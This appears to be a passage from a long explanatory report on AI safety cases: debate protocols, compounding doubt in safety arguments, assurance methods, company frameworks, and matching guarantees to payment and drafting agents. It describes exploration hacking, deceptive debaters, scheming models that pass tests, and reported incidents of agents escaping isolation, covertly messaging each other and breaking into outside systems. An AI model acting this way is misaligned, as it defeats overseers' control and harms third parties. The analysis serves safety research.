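A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developers would see the rewards level off, just as they would at a real equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest several possible tests, such as training the estimator further against a fixed prover and checking whether the prover's reward falls, but they don't know how to get a robust guarantee.

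A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that neither side can find the mistake in a reasonable time. The researchers hope that the prover-estimator format makes this a losing strategy. The format works only for questions where small changes in the estimator's probabilities don't change the final answer. For other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, but shared biases won't. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one small question wouldn't notice.

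The experimental evidence is also limited. In earlier studies, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. That benefit hasn't carried over to cases where debaters and judges have much the same information, which is closer to the research agent's situation.

Two of the four claims fail in a high-stakes setting, because even a few errors are unacceptable and online training comes too late to prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues offer some ideas for such settings, though they are far from confident in them. One is to hold debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This would stop the bad actions that debate catches, but the remaining error rate would still be an average. Another is to use methods for detecting exploration hacking to generate training cases so similar to real use that deployment brings few surprises.

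They also hope that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, so that the remaining errors are minor. This seems plausible for accidental errors, but an agent that wants to cause harm would look for severe errors that people miss.

The sketch could still be useful without a solution for high-stakes settings. An early system might do valuable safety research under conditions controlled carefully enough to count as low-stakes, and that research could help with later systems.

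### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a complete safety case might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied what this means for very small probabilities. A calculation gives the probability of harm if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

> P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a proof puts the chance of a catastrophic leak at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case the chance of a leak is one in 1,000. The possibility of an unsound argument then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the total risk, which is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Lowering the proof's figure to zero would barely change the total.

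A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where dosing errors can be fatal, roughly 1–2% of drug administrations involve one.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. A computer-checked proof about the office agent's gateway makes a calculation error very unlikely, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the mail system sends copies to addresses missing from the model.

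In general, doubt about an argument could mean that the risk is lower than stated just as well as higher, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Some doubt always remains because every argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is one in 10,000. In the example, if the chance of a leak when both are unsound is still one in 1,000, the risk from flawed arguments falls to one in ten million.

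Independence is again the difficult part, because two arguments that use the same faulty definition of a leak will fail together. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. These at least rely on different kinds of evidence.

Doubts also add up within a single case. If each of the four claims in the debate case has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, by Boole's inequality. If a case needs 20 such claims, that chance could be as low as zero.

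### Whether to put a number on confidence

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for deciding how far to trust a safety case. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible" assurance, meaning that the assessors have considered possible objections so thoroughly that no new information should change their conclusion.

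Assessors look at a case from three perspectives, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls positive, negative and residual. They check that the argument is sound, search for defeaters, and decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes software for checking such cases, explains that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement.

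Once the argument is sound, the method does allow assessors to use subjective probabilities for parts of the case, to express how well the evidence supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, also allows them to combine these probabilities cautiously with their doubts. For example, assessors might be 95% confident in a claim if the mail system keeps no hidden copies, but think there is a 10% chance that it keeps some. If they assume that the claim is false in that case, their confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

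A simpler score is the fraction of listed doubts, or defeaters, that the writers have resolved. If they list ten and resolve eight, the case scores 8 out of 10. But the score doesn't show how serious the other two are, and a team that thought of only three defeaters and resolved them all would get full marks.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI and questions whether estimating a probability for the top claim is worth the effort. According to the paper, the method will probably be more useful for comparisons, such as finding which of two subclaims has weaker support. The paper also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence.

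These objections are good reasons to distrust a precise figure such as 85.5%. They are weaker against the rough calculation by Ord and colleagues, which needs only the order of magnitude. A company that quotes a risk of one in a billion without accounting for the chance that its argument is flawed is in effect treating that chance as zero.

### Safety cases at AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability, which makes rigorous cases harder to produce than in aviation or nuclear power.

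Bu's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. The documentation covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the argument.

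Most of these rules govern how people check the argument. Following them all makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw, but it doesn't establish a limit on the harm a run could cause.

The dissent report addresses a common criticism of safety cases. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that people asked to argue that a system is safe may look for reasons to believe it is. The paper also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Writing a safety case makes researchers face problems that are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use.

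Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because test planes don't crash. They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The danger is "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision that someone has already made. OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this criticism because they apply before and during training.

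According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the system failures behind modern aircraft accidents have come from flawed safety requirements, never from a failure to verify that the systems met them. In the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers hadn't properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor. They therefore criticise the Guaranteed Safe AI framework for covering only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering. The framework doesn't explicitly include the search for hazards, the check that the requirements cover them, or the overall safety case.

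They recognise that these steps are difficult for general-purpose models, whose developers don't know where customers will use them. When engineers can't get strong assurance for one component, they normally add another that compensates for it, as the gateway does for the office agent. Long (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how agents work.

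Other critics doubt that developers can gather enough evidence. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives roughly a 15% chance that the evidence will look quite favourable. Even then, its author would lower the probability that a model is scheming, or hiding harmful aims while it appears to cooperate, only to about 3%. To reach a risk of 0.25%, developers would need further evidence about 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Ordinary behavioural tests may not provide it, because a scheming model would try to pass them.

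## Choosing the form of guarantee a deployment decision needs

The same guarantee can be enough for one deployment decision and useless for another, so the choice of form has to start with the harm a failure could cause. One version of the office agent drafts 1,000 emails a day, and an employee reads each one before sending it. Another version pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day from an account that holds $20 million, and nobody checks the payments. Losing the whole balance would bankrupt the company.

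### Six questions about the harm

The choice of guarantee depends partly on whether harms add up or a single one could be ruinous. Mistakes in drafts add up. If each takes a few minutes of an employee's time, the company cares about the yearly total, and a limit on the average controls that directly. The payment agent makes small mistakes too, but no later savings could make up for the loss of $20 million. A limit on its average loss therefore has to be converted into a limit on the chance of losing that much. Suppose the vendor guarantees an average loss of at most $1 per payment, or $365,000 a year. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing $20 million within the year is at most 365,000/20,000,000, or about 1.8%. If the owners accept a chance of only 0.1%, the average loss has to be at most about 5 cents per payment.

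When a guarantee has to hold depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A guarantee about the accounts at the end of the day is enough if the bank can recall payments until midnight, but if every transfer is final, the guarantee has to cover each step. The company can sometimes make harm reversible. If it holds every payment for a day before releasing it, it can undo most mistakes, but it pays suppliers a day late.

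The more tasks an agent performs, the smaller the risk per task must be, and at some point testing can't show that the risk is small enough. If an agent makes 365,000 payments a year, keeping the yearly chance of a ruinous payment to 0.1% requires a chance per payment of at most one in 365 million. It would take about 1.1 billion clean tests to support that figure. If the agent made one payment a month, the limit would be one in 12,000, and the company could run the 36,000 clean tests needed to support it.

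Copies of an agent can fail together because they share a model and receive the same updates. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, and the company can absorb ten wrong payments in a day but not 1,000. If errors are independent, more than ten in a day is practically impossible. If they all come from a shared flaw that appears on one day in 10,000 and makes every payment that day go wrong, the average error rate is the same, but the chance of such a day within a year is 3.6%. The company then needs a limit on the chance of a bad day or a bad update, not just of a bad payment.

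The payment agent also reads invoices that anyone can send. A failure rate measured on ordinary invoices does not apply to an attacker who searches for an invoice that makes the agent fail. An attack success rate is more useful, but only if the number of attempts is limited.

Finally, the damage depends on how fast someone catches an error. The payment agent makes about 42 payments an hour. If a flaw misdirects every payment and no payment can exceed $5,000, stopping the agent within an hour limits the loss to about $210,000. If nobody notices for four days, the flaw could empty the account. When the company corrects errors quickly and no single error costs much, it is in the low-stakes setting, where average performance is what counts.

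These answers point to different forms:

| Situation | Enough by itself | Needs converting | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms are small and add up | Limit on average harm | Chance of harm per task, multiplied by its size | Eventual safety without a rate |
| One harm ends everything | Proof or hard limit that rules it out | Average or chance per task, over the whole exposure | Bounds on violations that allow offsetting |
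| Nobody can undo the harm | Limit at every moment | Limit at the end of a task, if a delay makes harm reversible | Plans to retrain afterwards |
| The exposure is very large | Proof or hard limit | Chance per task, if evidence can support one small enough | A few thousand clean tests |
| Copies fail together | Hard limit on all copies combined | Chance per task, restated per day or per update | Sums that assume independence |
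| Someone chooses inputs to cause harm | Proof for every input | Success rate per attack, with a cap on attempts | Failure rate on ordinary tasks |
| Errors take months to notice | Limits that hold from the first task | Monitoring, with the harm done during the delay added | Alarms that count only known errors |

### The same claims for two agents

Suppose a vendor offers the same six claims for both agents.

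| Claim | Drafting agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost at most $1 per task on average | Expected cost of at most $365,000 a year, to weigh against the time saved | Up to a 1.8% chance of bankruptcy each year |
| At most one task in 10,000 contains a mistake | About 37 faulty drafts a year, before review | About 37 wrong payments a year, of any size |
| Mistakes eventually stop | No date, so no help | No date, so no help |
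| A program caps what can go to new recipients each day | Little need, since an employee approves every email | With a cap of $5,000, a loss to new accounts of at most $1.8 million a year |
| For every input, nothing goes to a recipient outside an approved list | Prevents some leaks but also blocks mail to new clients | Stops transfers to a thief's account, if the list is right |
| An alarm sounds if the error rate is too high, with at most a 5% chance of ever being false | Useful, since staff can correct drafts in the meantime | Too late if the first error empties the account |

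The company can reasonably launch the drafting agent based on the first two claims and the alarm. For the payment agent, it needs the proof and the cap before the other claims become useful. It could apply the approved list to large payments and allow small payments to new suppliers up to the daily cap. The company would then survive even if every new account belonged to a thief and nobody noticed for a year.

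The agent could still pay an approved supplier $20 million for a $2,000 invoice without breaking either rule, so the company also needs a limit on the size of each payment. Once ordinary programs enforce all of these limits, the average loss and the error rate are the right measures for the small mistakes that remain.

The safety claims about the drafting agent depend on the employee who reviews its drafts. If one draft in 10,000 is faulty, the reviewer sees a faulty draft about once every ten days and may stop reading carefully. If the reviewer misses half of the faulty drafts, about 18 go out each year. If one of those could ruin the company, the drafting agent needs hard limits too.

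### Aviation's limit on the average and limit on the flight

Aviation regulators have long required failures to be less likely the more severe their effects. *AC 25.1309-1*, guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first issued in 1982, establishes this principle, and *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines the classes of severity. A "major" failure, for example, significantly reduces safety margins or the aircraft's capabilities. Under the usual limits, each kind of major failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours on average, each hazardous kind once in ten million, and each catastrophic kind once in a billion.

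The last figure came from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once every million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so all systems together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million flight hours. They divided this limit among an assumed 100 ways in which systems could cause a catastrophe.

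Because the limit is an average, a design can meet it even if some flights are dangerous. Suppose a backup pump has a one in 100,000 chance of having failed without anyone noticing. If it has, the aircraft crashes when the main pump fails, which has a one in 10,000 chance per flight hour. The average risk is the product, one in a billion per flight hour, so the design meets the limit. But passengers on a flight that takes off with a failed backup face a risk of one in 10,000 per hour, 100,000 times the average. Engineers call this the specific risk of that flight.

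US regulations used to allow aircraft with a hidden fault that could combine with a second failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed this after hidden failures had contributed to accidents. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from any two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. They must also make the inspections identified in their safety analysis part of mandatory maintenance. The change came 14 years after an advisory group recommended consistent rules and four years after Europe adopted them.

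A third rule doesn't use probabilities at all. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

A software update could silently turn off the payment agent's check against the approved list. The average loss over many years might still be low, but the company would be at high risk of a large loss for as long as the fault lasted. A test payment to an unapproved account every morning would reveal the fault within a day. A second limit, enforced by the bank, would keep the account from being emptied if the first check failed.

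### Failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial control systems, uses different units for different safeguards. An emergency valve that has to close at most once a year gets a limit on the probability that it fails when needed, averaged over time. A safeguard that acts more often, or works continuously, gets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The standard has four levels:

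| Level | Failures per demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If a valve fails once in 1,000 demands and pressure in the tank becomes dangerous once a year, the plant can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the pressure becomes dangerous every hour, the plant can expect about nine accidents a year with the same valve.

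The chance that the valve fails when needed depends on how often engineers test it, because a broken valve may show no sign of trouble until someone tries to close it. If it breaks at a rate of *r* per hour and engineers test it every *T* hours, then for small values of *r* × *T*,

> average chance that it is broken when needed ≈ *r* × *T* / 2

With a rate of one in a million per hour and a yearly test, the average chance is about one in 230. A monthly test lowers it to about one in 2,700. Just before each test, the chance is twice the average, so the average again understates the risk at some times.

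Developers often report an AI safeguard's success rate per attack, for example that a filter blocks 99% of attacks. On average, that filter lets through one attack per century if someone attacks once a year, but ten a day if there are 1,000 attacks a day. Since attackers choose how often they try, the developer can't base a deployment decision on the 99% until it caps the number of attempts, perhaps by closing an account after its third suspicious request.

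### What AI developers and lawmakers ask for

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for the company's most capable models from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work and another before the public can use it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 lists the four layers behind these reviews in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026): training the model to act as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone in time to intervene.

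None of the published accounts gives a probability that all the layers fail. The clearest number comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. That would limit the harm from an error if the decision came at once, but an incident on September 20 took much longer. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. The payment agent would make about 100 payments in that time. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore plan for the whole delay from the first error to the stop.

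OpenAI's safeguards also have to deal with copies of a model that act together. The company has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in a shared store of software packages. They used the same store to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. An estimate that treated those agents as independent would have been invalid.

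The reviews can have an effect even without a number. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It did not claim that its isolated environments could not be breached.

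OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable such harm is for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". But the framework doesn't state what probability is acceptable, over what period or for how many users. The EU code doesn't set a common probability either, and has developers define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

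The framework mainly uses tiers of capability rather than a limit on harm. At the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Capability is much easier to test than the chance of a rare disaster, and OpenAI has treated models as having reached a tier when it couldn't rule that out. Tiers are a sensible way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They don't show how much harm remains once those safeguards are in place, and a very capable model with excellent safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can misuse.

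OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, has the same gap. It forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For models at the "Critical" level, this requirement also applies during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

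*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. It also wants evidence of safety before release, independent checks on developers' claims and the power to halt a deployment.

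The summary gives no figure for acceptable risk. It does propose a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could mean anything from taking reasonable care to ensuring that harm never happens.

Some releases can't be reversed. The clearest case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Once people have their own copies, the developer can't monitor, retrain or shut down those copies. A guarantee that depends on doing any of these things doesn't help, so the evidence of safety has to be good enough by the day of release.

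### Whether to set a number for catastrophe

People who want very low numerical limits on AI risk often cite the targets used in other industries. The target for US highway bridges is about a one in 4,300 chance of failure over 75 years. The US nuclear regulator aims for a power plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and fatal cancer. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a bridge collapse, and humanity might not recover, so it would be strange to accept a higher probability of one.

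A number would also show whether people who use the same words agree. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI also promises to keep risks at acceptable levels. Without a number, nobody can tell whether Christiano and OpenAI disagree about the size of the risk or about how much is acceptable.

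Critics reply that nobody could support such a number. Failures that rare would almost never appear in a test of practical length, and the result of expert judgement depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 and another at one in a million. Their ordinary average is about one in 200, while their geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is one in 10,000. If the limit is one in 1,000, the system fails by the first method and passes by the second. A developer that wants to pass will find reasons to prefer the geometric mean, and the public will see a precise figure with little evidence to support it.

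Supporters of limits can answer that if a developer can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, that is a reason to wait rather than to drop the requirement. Even a rough estimate can distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in a million, and the two call for very different decisions. Aviation can't verify that software meets its numerical limit on failures either. Regulators require a development process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse, and they don't ask manufacturers to estimate how often flight software will fail. A limit can therefore be useful even when no one measures whether a program meets it.

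The comparison with aviation is weakened by a difference in evidence. Aviation's limit began with a known accident rate, and decades of flights have shown that its process works. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and each new model may behave in ways that earlier ones did not. This is a strong reason not to treat a figure of one in a billion as established, but a much weaker reason not to ask developers for a rough probability, the assumptions behind it and what would change their minds.

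Another objection is that strict limits ignore what people lose by waiting. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks, and that it is imperative to keep building smarter systems. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Suppose that releasing a model a year earlier would save 10,000 lives through better medicine, with a one in a million chance of an accident that kills a million people. On average, the accident risk amounts to one death against 10,000 lives saved, so a rule that forbade the release would do far more harm than good.

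People who favour strict limits can accept this calculation in general but reject it for the worst cases. If an accident could kill everyone, the loss would include all future generations, and an average is a poor guide to a loss that nobody could recover from. They argue that a delay lets society release the model later with better evidence. But patients who die during the delay can't benefit from a later release. Many of the benefits may also come from uses that a company can make safe with narrower limits, such as a drug-discovery model that works only for approved laboratories. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is true of the most valuable uses.

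British safety regulators use a compromise that could help, weighing benefits and costs only when a risk is below a ceiling. For members of the public, they generally treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable, whatever the benefits, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, an operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This approach still requires an estimate of the risk, so it addresses the worry about lost benefits better than the worry about evidence.

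Any numerical limit also has to cover the total risk from all releases. Suppose ten developers each release ten models a year, and each release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 1% a year and about 40% over 50 years. Every developer could meet a limit of one in 10,000 per release, yet none would have agreed to the total risk. Only governments, probably several acting together, could set and enforce a limit on that total.
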